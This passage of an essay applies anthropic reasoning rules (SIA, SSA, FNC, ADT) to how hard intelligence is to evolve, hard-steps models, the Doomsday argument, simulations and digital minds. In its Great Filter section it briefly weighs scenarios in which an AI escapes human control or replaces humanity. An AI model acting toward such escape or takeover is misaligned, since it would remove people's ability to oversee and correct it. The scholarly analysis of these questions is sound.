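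| Rule | Easy case against hard case | Odds for the easy case |
|---|---|---|
| At least one observer exists | Probability 1 against 0.63 | 1.6 to 1 |
| SIA | 100,000 expected civilisations against 1 | 100,000 to 1 |
| FNC, if no two observers share all their memories | Probability 100,000$\epsilon$ against $\epsilon$ | 100,000 to 1 |
| ADT, total altruist | 100,000 expected winners against 1 expected loser | Bets at 100,000 to 1, with credence still 1/2 |

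The 0.63 in the first row is the chance that at least one of a million planets produces a civilisation when each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, or $1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}$. FIC gives the same odds, because Brewer and colleagues show that its selection term cancels the number of observers and leaves only the chance that any observers exist. In the FNC row, $\epsilon$ is the tiny chance that a given civilisation produces someone with exactly your memories.

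For the last row, suppose that one person in each civilisation can buy a coupon that pays £1 in the easy case. If they all decide alike, a total altruist will pay up to £100,000/100,001. An average altruist, who counts a world with no buyers as zero, will pay only about 61p, equivalent to odds of 1.6 to 1. The result depends on how many people face the choice. In *Anthropic decision theory* (2011), Armstrong notes that the Presumptuous Philosopher's argument fails if each universe contains only one such philosopher, however many other people live there.

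With 10<sup>22</sup> planets instead of a million, some civilisation is practically certain to exist in both cases, so the odds in the first row fall to 1 to 1, while SIA's stay at 100,000 to 1. But the selection effect can hide only so much difficulty in a universe of that size. If intelligence arose on one planet in 10<sup>1000</sup>, the chance of even one civilisation among 10<sup>22</sup> planets would be about 10<sup>-978</sup>, and our existence would be overwhelming evidence against the hypothesis under every rule that takes existence into account. Difficulty that extreme is plausible only if the universe is vastly larger. Neal notes that most current cosmological theories favour an infinite universe, so we can't dismiss extreme difficulty for requiring such a large one.

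Under SIA, we can dismiss the hypothesis that intelligence is hard to produce even when ordinary evidence strongly favors it. Shulman and Bostrom imagine evidence that makes this hypothesis a trillion trillion times as probable as its rival. Someone who uses SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the hypothesis is false.

### Late arrival and an empty sky

SIA counts only observers who share your evidence, so it doesn't favour the easiest evolution imaginable. That evidence includes the fact that humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, few civilisations would be the first on such an old planet.

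In a simple model, intelligence arises on each planet at a constant rate $\lambda$, so the expected wait is $1/\lambda$. The number of planets where it first arises at age $t$ is proportional to $\lambda e^{-\lambda t}$, which is greatest when $\lambda=1/t$. If $\lambda$ is much smaller, few planets ever produce intelligence, and if it is much larger, most produced it long before age $t$. Intelligence arose on Earth when the planet was about 4.5 billion years old, so in this model SIA favours an expected wait of about that length.

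We also see no sign of other civilisations, although a single one could have spread through the galaxy in a small fraction of the galaxy's age. Neal writes the probability that someone with your memories exists as

$$p\,e^{-fpV}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that such a person arises if no other species interferes, $f$ reflects how readily species explore or communicate, and $V$ reflects how many opportunities they have had to reach us. The product $fpV$ is the expected number of species that would have colonised the Earth or made themselves known by now. Raising $p$ makes your existence more likely, but it also makes it more likely that another species got here first. The expression is largest when $fpV=1$. Under FNC, it is therefore not very surprising that we have seen no other species, and it would not be very surprising to discover one somewhat further away.

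In the million-planet example, this effect can outweigh SIA's preference for the easy case. Suppose each other civilisation had a chance $c$ of becoming visible to us. In the easy case, about 100,000 of them would have had to stay invisible, which has probability $e^{-100{,}000c}$. If $c$ is about 1 in 8,700, this cancels SIA's preference. If $c$ is 1 in 1,000, the hard case is favoured by more than 10<sup>38</sup> to 1.

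But nobody knows $c$, and SIA also favours explanations of the empty sky that allow many civilisations to exist unseen. Suppose you are 99.9% confident that any other civilisation would be visible, and assign the remaining 0.1% to travel and communication between stars being impossible. The expected number of civilisations with an empty sky is then 100 in the easy case (0.1% of 100,000) and less than one in the hard case, so SIA still favours the easy case by more than 100 to 1. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that under SIA intelligence may be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not so rare that most of the resources for creating observers go unused.

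### Octopuses and crows

Anyone who rejects SIA has to look at the evolutionary record. If your reference class is the people of evolved civilisations, every step in your own ancestry was certain to appear in that record, however unlikely the step was. But nothing guaranteed that a step would happen twice, or in a lineage that did not lead to you. Convergent evolution, in which lineages develop the same ability independently, can therefore count as evidence about how hard that ability is to evolve.

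Shulman and Bostrom argue that animals such as octopuses and crows, whose intelligence evolved separately from ours, rule out some of the ways in which intelligence could have been hard to evolve. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses went on to evolve large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Ruling out some of the ways should lower our total credence that intelligence was hard to evolve, because that total is the sum of our credences in each way.

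The estimated difficulty of producing intelligence need not fall far. Octopuses and crows inherited their nervous systems from the ancestor they share with us, and the evolution of nervous systems may have been the improbable step. Similarly, eyes evolved in many lineages, but all of them rely on light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. Animal brains may also work in ways that do not scale up to human abilities, just as a program that plays excellent chess can't easily learn to do anything else.

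No other species is known to have reached human-level intelligence, but this is weak evidence that the last stretch of its evolution is hard, because humans have caused mass extinctions and now occupy the niche that such a species would need. The evidence is consistent with intelligence evolving easily, with a hard step between crows and humans, or with an ancestral worm having an unusually promising brain.

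### Carter's timing argument

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter used the timing of human evolution to argue that intelligence is rare. The Sun will probably make the Earth uninhabitable in a little over a billion years, so humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through the available time. We can't calculate the expected time for intelligence to evolve, but there is no obvious reason for it to match the lifetime of a star, so it is probably much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we should have appeared earlier in the Earth's history. Carter concluded that it is much longer, and that most planets like ours become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves.

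This conclusion depends on the rule as well as the date. Under SSA, you take it for granted that your planet succeeded within its habitable period $T$. In the constant-rate model, the probability density of success at time $t$ is then

$$\frac{\lambda e^{-\lambda t}}{1-e^{-\lambda T}}$$

For slow rates this is close to $1/T$ and barely depends on the rate. An expected wait of 100 billion years fits the date of our arrival almost as well as one of 10<sup>1000</sup> years, so a broad prior leaves most of the probability on very long waits. SIA has no such denominator, so a rate ten times slower makes a hypothesis ten times less probable.

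Carter's argument led to the idea of hard steps, evolutionary transitions whose expected waiting time exceeds the period in which a planet is habitable. The chance of completing $n$ of them by time $t$ is proportional to $t^n$. So if a planet completes them all within its habitable period, the chance that it does so in the first fraction $x$ of that period is $x^n$. Earth has 1.1 billion habitable years left, which makes $x$ about 0.8. The chance of finishing as early as we did is then 80% with one hard step, 51% with three, 21% with seven and 1% with twenty.

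This model rules out hundreds of hard steps, though seven is not a sharp limit. Carter originally allowed only one or two, because he expected the Earth to stay habitable for the Sun's full ten billion years. The number rose as scientists shortened that estimate, and his later paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) has the new figure in its title.

The formula limits the number of hard steps, but not their difficulty. The economist Robin Hanson compares them to locks that someone has to pick by trial and error within an hour. Suppose there are five locks, and you hear only about people who open all of them in time. A lock that would normally take ten hours and one that would normally take a million years will both appear to have taken about fifteen minutes.

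For AI, it matters more where the hard steps lie in evolutionary history. Engineers already have computers, so they don't need to reproduce the first cell or the first multicellular animal. If there were seven hard steps and human intelligence was the last, the other six should be scattered at random over the previous 4.5 billion years. There is about a 0.8% chance that one of them fell within the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

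The model can fail to account for one kind of difficulty. Nervous systems might evolve easily but usually in a form that cannot develop further, and the first form to appear might then keep better ones from becoming established. Evolution would stall on most planets, and its timing on the few others would not look unusual.

### Whether there were any hard steps

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there were no hard steps. They think we arrived late because the Earth could not support us earlier. Humans need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level, and the atmosphere did not reliably reach that until about 400 million years ago, when 91% of the Earth's history so far had passed. Intelligence could have evolved fairly quickly once it was possible, the option Carter dismissed.

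Hard-steps theorists also point out that several crucial transitions seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues reply that the first success may have prevented others, or that the others may have died out without a trace. The photosynthetic organelles of plants and algae descend from a bacterium that an ancestor absorbed more than a billion years ago, and biologists widely treated this as a unique event. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired similar structures from a different bacterium about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had died out long ago, we would probably never have learned of this second event.

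The proposal by Mills and colleagues undermines the inference from our late arrival to the rarity of intelligence. They don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and they accept that the rise of oxygen may itself have been improbable. But their proposal also counts against recent hard steps. If the final stages could begin only 400 million years ago, we have used about 27% of the time available for them, and the chance of finishing three hard steps that early is 2%.

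Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, argue for two very hard transitions, the genetic code and symbolic language. A code is useless without something to interpret it. In a cell, the machinery that reads the genes is built from instructions in the genes, so the two had to develop together. Language had a similar problem, because shared symbols help only groups that already cooperate, and the most rewarding kinds of cooperation depend on shared symbols. Prokopenko and colleagues support this with game-theory models, but call it a conjecture and do not estimate how improbable either transition was.

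The early start of life might seem to show that at least the genetic code was easy. Brewer and colleagues assume that life began 500 million years after the Earth formed, and derive the FIC likelihood for the rate $\lambda$ at which it begins on a habitable planet:

$$\left(1-e^{-N\lambda T}\right)\times\frac{\lambda e^{-\lambda t_a}}{1-e^{-\lambda T}}$$

The first factor is the chance that life begins on at least one of $N$ planets. The second is the expression from Carter's argument, with $t_a$ as the date of life's origin and $T$ as the time available for it. If $T$ is ten billion years, the best-fitting rate is two origins per billion years, but its likelihood is only about 7 times that of very slow rates. Brewer and colleagues conclude that the early start doesn't rule out pessimistic estimates.

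FNC gives a far stronger result because it leaves out the denominator. It favors the best-fitting rate over a rate of one origin per 10<sup>15</sup> years by more than 700,000 to 1. With a million planets, FIC gives odds of 7 to 1 for the same comparison, so most of the strength of FNC's result comes from the rule.

Hard steps after the origin of life weaken the evidence further. If life's origin was the first of seven hard steps and human intelligence was the last, the expected date of the first is about 640 million years after the Earth formed, however improbable that step was. An origin at 500 million years is then unsurprising.

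### What working AI systems add

When Shulman and Bostrom wrote, evolution was one of the few sources of evidence about whether anyone could build a generally capable AI system. By late 2026 such systems write software and do research-level mathematics, and measurements of their performance are far more direct evidence about the feasibility of AI than octopus behavior is. These measurements also avoid the selection effect. As with sonar in Shulman's comparison, we could have existed on a planet without AI, so success in building it counts as ordinary evidence whichever rule we use.

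However, we can't reverse the evolutionary argument and infer from the success of today's AI systems that intelligence was easy to evolve. These systems learned from an enormous record of human writing, code and images, using methods that people designed, and evolution had neither advantage. If Prokopenko and colleagues are right that language was one of the great obstacles, humans had already overcome it before these systems were built, so the systems' success can't show how hard it was to overcome.

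Neural network training counts against one version of the hard hypothesis. Shulman and Bostrom describe a world in which workable algorithms for intelligence are rare and no path of gradual improvement leads to them. Engineers train neural networks through many small adjustments, so a gradual path exists, at least for systems that learn from human data.

The effect on our overall credence is probably modest. Suppose you gave 40% to evolution being easy and 20% each to the one great obstacle being the origin of life, the design of brains, or language. If AI convinced you that brain design was not the obstacle, your credence in easy evolution would rise only to 50%.

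Programs that developed language and general reasoning in a simulated world, without any human data, would be much stronger evidence. Prokopenko and colleagues cite experiments in which limits on attention and memory led artificially evolved agents to develop compressed internal representations, but these are far simpler than a shared language. Even a complete success would not make the origin of life easier to assess, because the programmers would have supplied the code and the machinery that runs it.

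## What the rules imply about digital minds and humanity's future

If AI systems become conscious, they could outnumber all the humans who have ever lived. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters about digital minds, which they defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 73% chance that people will ever create one and a 50% chance that they will do so by 2050. The median forecast was that, if the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, digital minds would have as much collective capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds likely or important.

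According to these forecasts, most minds may eventually be digital. Under some anthropic rules, the fact that you are human is strong evidence against such a future.

### An argument against superintelligence

*An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (Pereira 2017) begins with a difficulty for the SSSA. Humans are one of millions of animal species, and many of the others are probably conscious to some degree. If the reference class contains every conscious observer-moment, human ones are very unusual. Pereira therefore weights each observer-moment by its size, the amount of conscious experience in it, and calls the result the Super-Strong Self-Sampling Assumption. As an analogy, he notes that the Earth has more countries than oceans, but most of its surface is water. Under this weighting, a moment of a mouse's life counts for much less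 than a moment of a human's, and a creature with almost no consciousness counts for almost nothing.

Pereira applies this rule to machines whose intelligence exceeds that of the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human's exceeds a mouse's. If we create one such machine, he argues, we or our machines will probably create many, and they will account for most of the conscious experience that ever occurs. Human experience would then be a small and unusual part of it. Since we should expect our own experience to be fairly typical, we should lower our credence that such machines will exist. Because human-level AI is a stage on the way to them, we should lower our credence in it too, though by less.

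Pereira does not identify any obstacle to building superintelligence. Humanity might destroy itself first, or building it might be harder than people expect. His conclusion also concerns the universe as a whole, so superintelligence could still arise on Earth if few other civilisations produced it.

The argument fails if the machines are not conscious. The philosopher John Searle imagined a person in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions, without understanding any Chinese. He concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Pereira replies that single neurons don't understand anything either, and that even Searle thinks a machine that worked like a brain could be conscious. These replies support the possibility of conscious AI but don't show that advanced AI will be conscious.

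An online post, *The Anthropic Principle Tells Us That AGI Will Not Be Conscious*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. If powerful AI fills the future and you find yourself human, perhaps the AI has no experiences. The writer gives this argument little weight and thinks it more likely that anthropic reasoning is a poor way to predict a civilisation's future from inside it.

The fact that you are human doesn't determine which of these conclusions to draw. Suppose you assign a probability of 45% to vast numbers of conscious AIs, 45% to powerful AI without consciousness, and 10% to no powerful AI at all. Even if being human nearly rules out the conscious AIs, unconscious AI remains 4.5 times as probable as no powerful AI, so your credence in powerful AI falls only from 90% to 82%. The more confident you are on ordinary evidence that powerful AI is coming, the more the argument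 counts against machine consciousness rather than machine intelligence.

### Two worlds

Suppose world A contains 200 billion humans over all of history. World B contains the same number of humans and 200 trillion digital minds, none of which could mistake itself for a human. You begin with equal credence in each world, and you know that you are human.

If your reference class is all minds, you were certain to be human in A but had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being human in B, so SSA favours A by about 1,000 to 1. Pereira's rule gives the same odds if all the minds are the same size. If the class is humans only, you were certain to be human in both worlds, so the odds stay even. They are also even under SIA and FNC, because none of the digital minds could have your evidence or your memories.

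The choice of rule can outweigh the opinion of most experts. If you took the survey's 73% as your prior for world B, SSA with all minds in the reference class would reduce it to about 0.3%, although the respondents were not forecasting a population as large as world B's.

A commenter on the post about consciousness gives a similar example with 10<sup>11</sup> humans and 10<sup>50</sup> conscious AIs, and objects that if the humans in both universes follow SSA, half of them will be wrong. Another commenter replies that these humans are a tiny fraction of all observers, nearly all of whom will be right. In worlds A and B together, only about 1 mind in 1,000 would be wrong. But the digital minds are right because they can see that they are digital, and their success gives a human no obvious reason to trust the rule, which is right for only half of the people who share that human's evidence.

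### Simulated people

SIA gives a different answer if some of the digital minds have evidence like yours. Suppose 1% of them, or two trillion, are simulated people who live lives like ours and don't know they are simulated. World B then contains 11 times as many people who could have your evidence as world A does.

| Rule | No simulated people in B | Two trillion simulated people in B |
|---|---|---|
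| SSA, all minds | About 1,000 to 1 for A | 91 to 1 for A |
| SSA, only those who believe they are ordinary humans | Even | Even |
| SIA | Even | 11 to 1 for B |
| FNC, if no two people share all their memories | Even | 11 to 1 for B |

In 2003 Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is true: civilisations like ours almost always die out before they can run large numbers of such simulations, those that could run them almost never do, or we are almost certainly living in one. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by Teruji Thomas points out that the case for our being simulated is only as strong as our belief that simulated people outnumber the rest, a possibility Bostrom considered about one-third likely.

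SIA removes most of that doubt. Suppose you think there is a one-in-a-million chance that advanced civilisations run simulations containing a trillion times as many people like us as would otherwise exist. SIA multiplies the odds by a trillion, so the simulations become about a million times as probable as their absence. Shulman and Bostrom note that SIA can turn a small initial credence into near certainty even when the other evidence is strongly against it. SIA also raises the probability that AI is feasible, because advanced AI would make very large simulated populations easier to produce. Someone who uses SIA may therefore expect enormous numbers of digital minds, the opposite of what Pereira concludes.

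Pereira doubts that there could be so many simulations. A computer can't simulate the universe around it in real time, since it would have to simulate itself as well, so each level of simulation must contain less than the one that runs it. He accepts that a simulation could hold more minds than the reality outside it by simulating less of everything else, but thinks those minds would have an impoverished existence unlike ours. But his limit applies to simulations of whole universes. A civilisation with the resources of many stars could simulate more people than have ever lived on Earth using only a small part of its own universe.

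*Why doomsday arguments are better than simulation arguments* gives a different argument against Bostrom's conclusion, and contends that people who sympathise with the Doomsday argument should be especially ready to reject that conclusion.

### The Doomsday argument

The Doomsday argument, which FIC reproduced for Alice, applies SSA to your place in the order of human births. If your reference class is the $N$ humans who will ever live, the chance of having your exact birth rank is $1/N$, so a total ten times as large becomes ten times less probable.

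Suppose that the total number of humans who will ever live is between 10<sup>11</sup>, roughly the number born so far, and 10<sup>20</sup>, and that every factor of ten in that range is equally likely. The chance that the total exceeds a trillion is then 89%. Weighting each possible total $N$ by $1/N$ reduces that chance to 10%.

SIA restores the 89%, because it gives a world with $N$ humans an extra weight of $N$, which cancels the factor of $1/N$. FNC also gives 89%, because only one place in history could produce someone with your memories, however many people come later.

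Under FIC the reduction remains, and Brewer and colleagues show that it is the same whether or not Alice includes her birth rank from the start. If she leaves it out, the chance that she exists grows in proportion to $N$, but the chance that she is selected is $1/N$, so the two cancel. Learning her rank then introduces another factor of $1/N$.

One objection to the factor of $1/N$ is that the last human alive, if she knew she was the last, would have to conclude by the same reasoning that few people had lived before her. Brewer and colleagues accept this inference. They add that a real survivor could hardly know that nobody else was left, and would have far better evidence about the past than we have about the future. They also point out that giving misleading results for unusual data doesn't refute ordinary statistical methods. But if 20 trillion humans will live, the Doomsday argument misleads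 all of the first 200 billion, who are only 1% of the total but include everyone with evidence like ours.

Armstrong turns the argument into a choice between two coupons. One pays £1 if event X happens, and the other pays £1 if event Y happens. Both events have probability $p$, but X would ensure humanity's survival, while Y is unrelated to it. In total, $\Omega$ humans live if X happens and only $\omega$ if it doesn't.

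A total altruist values the coupons equally. An average utilitarian divides each gain by the number of people who ever live, which gives these values:

$$\text{X coupon: }\frac{p}{\Omega}\qquad\qquad \text{Y coupon: }p\left(\frac{p}{\Omega}+\frac{1-p}{\omega}\right)$$

The X coupon pays only when the population is large, so its £1 barely changes the average. The Y coupon may pay when the population is small. If $p$ is 1/2 and the possible populations are 20 trillion and 200 billion, the average utilitarian values the Y coupon 50.5 times as highly. The average utilitarian still thinks that survival has probability 1/2, even though this preference looks like a fear of extinction.

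The same reasoning applies to worlds A and B, although Armstrong does not discuss them. Suppose all the humans are average utilitarians who include digital minds in the average. Although their credence in A remains 1/2, they will bet on A at odds of about 1,000 to 1, because their winnings in A would raise the average about 1,000 times as much as equal losses in B would lower it.

### The Great Filter

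SIA cancels the Doomsday argument, but combined with the fact that we see no alien civilisations, it gives another reason to expect a short future. Robin Hanson used the name Great Filter for whatever prevents almost every star from producing a civilisation that spreads through space. The obstacles may lie in our past, such as the origin of life, or in our future. Katja Grace's thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), examines what anthropic rules imply about where the obstacles lie. If they lie mostly in the future, many civilisations reach our stage before they fail. SIA favours this possibility because it favours hypotheses with more observers at our stage.

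Xu puts numbers on this in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, a 2021 post based on interviews with Carl Shulman. Suppose we infer from the empty sky that the chance of a star producing a civilisation like ours, multiplied by the chance that such a civilisation spreads between galaxies, is about one in ten billion. Suppose also that the first chance is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range from one in ten billion up to 1. The prior probability that more than one star in ten produces a civilisation like ours is then 10%. SIA raises this to 90%. If that many stars do, each such civilisation has less than one chance in a billion of spreading. The model is too simple at the top of the range, where we would expect to see some neighbours.

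In *SIA says AI is no big threat*, Grace argues that the obstacle ahead of us is not an AI that escapes human control and transforms the reachable universe. Such an AI would spread through space, which is what the filter prevents. If earlier civilisations nearby had produced such AIs, we would see the results. So if we are about to produce one, we must be the first in our region to come this far, and SIA counts against hypotheses on which so few civilisations reach our stage.

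This is less reassuring than the post's title suggests, because SIA makes obstacles after our stage more likely, and an AI that destroyed humanity and then failed to spread would be such an obstacle.

SSA gives opposite answers depending on whether the reference class includes AIs. Suppose either that AI replaces humanity after 200 billion humans have lived and 200 trillion digital minds follow, or that humanity continues without such AI until 20 trillion humans have lived. With only humans in the class, SSA favours the AI takeover by 100 to 1, because it involves fewer humans. With all minds in the class, SSA favours continued human history by 10 to 1. Grace argues in *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future filters* that SIA and FNC both raise the expected size of future obstacles, and that SSA generally does so for obstacles between stages in the reference class, but this agreement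 doesn't extend to an AI that spreads through space.

Shulman and Bostrom reply that the strength of Grace's argument about AI depends on how plausible other explanations of the empty sky are, and that the simulation hypothesis probably makes the argument irrelevant anyway. Xu develops the point about simulation. Suppose that, per galaxy, civilisations that spread would simulate a trillion times as many people at our stage as would exist if civilisations were common but always failed to spread. SIA then favours the hypothesis of spreading and simulation by a trillion to one. It favours hypotheses on which enough civilisations expand to claim most of the resources for computing, but does not strongly favour any one of these over the others. It therefore no longer implies that unsimulated civilisations usually fail to spread.

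The reply succeeds only by making it nearly certain that we are simulated. If we assume we are not, we no longer count the simulated people, and Grace's argument applies again. If we are simulated, the simulation may well stop before we leave Earth, because simulating an early civilisation would take far fewer resources than simulating one that had spread through space. In both cases, someone who uses SIA has little reason to expect our civilisation to spread through space. Xu doesn't endorse SIA and prefers an approach closer to ADT.

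### Counting observer-moments in software

The odds for worlds A and B depend on how many digital minds B contains. The survey's welfare forecast does not determine that number, because a welfare capacity equal to that of a billion humans could belong to a billion minds with human capacity or to a million minds with a thousand times that capacity each.

Counting observer-moments avoids part of the problem. If a conscious AI system held a million conversations at once, we might not know whether it was one mind or a million. The SSSA doesn't require an answer, as long as we can add up the experience in all the conversations.

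It does require a way to measure that experience. If we count subjective time, as *Observation Selection Theory* suggests, and the digital minds in world B think a thousand times as fast as humans and run for as many years, the odds for A are a million to 1 instead of 1,000 to 1. If we count clock time, they stay at 1,000 to 1. Even with subjective time, extra speed makes no difference if the minds live the same lives in less time and then stop.

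Pereira's weighting by size has an equally large effect. If each digital mind has a thousand times as much experience per moment as a human, the odds at normal speed are again a million to 1. If it has a thousandth as much, the odds are only 2 to 1. Pereira suggests that $\Phi$, a quantity from the integrated information theory of consciousness, might measure size, and admits that human experience may be too small a share of the total for us to be typical. We would need to establish the measure independently, because if we chose it to make humans typical among animals, our typicality would be an assumption and could not count as evidence about AI.

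Bostrom briefly considered giving more weight to moments of greater clarity, intensity or focus. He left open whether you should then expect to be a lucid thinker rather than a muddled one, and whether finding that you spend an unusual amount of time on anthropic reasoning would be private evidence for such a weighting.

The odds also depend on whether identical runs of a program have separate experiences. Suppose that the operators in world B run every digital mind on three machines with the same inputs, to catch hardware errors. The odds for A rise from about 1,000 to 1 to about 3,000 to 1 if each run has its own experience, but don't change if the three runs share one. We couldn't learn which is right by observing the program's behaviour.

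Using FNC doesn't require settling this, because extra exact copies don't change whether *someone* has a given set of memories. But exact copies also break Neal's condition that no two observers share all their memories. Brains will almost never match by chance, but anyone who can copy a digital mind can make a match on purpose. This is an inference from Neal's condition, though Xu makes the related criticism that FNC assumes there are no duplicates and then strongly favours worlds full of simulations, where many duplicates would exist.

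Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so two copies of a model given the same text soon diverge. If such a system were conscious, its position would resemble Armstrong's example of copies that each see different random bits. Suppose it doesn't know whether it is running once or a hundred times, considers both equally likely, and chooses each word from ten equally probable options. Under FNC, the odds of a hundred copies against one would start at 1 to 1 and rise to 10 to 1 after one word, 63 to 1 after two and 95 to 1 after three, whichever words it chose. If its operators made it always choose the most probable word, the copies would never diverge and the odds would stay at 1 to 1. SIA would give 100 to 1 in both cases, if identical runs count separately.

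ADT avoids these credences, but the copies still need to know whether their decisions are linked. Armstrong describes copies of Beauty who differ in their taste for a colour. By analogy, copies of a program could treat their decisions as linked when a few different words would not change the outcome, but not when the choice is so close that those words might change it. They would also need to know how much each copy matters. A total altruist, for example, would have to decide whether three identical runs of a happy mind are worth three times as much as one.
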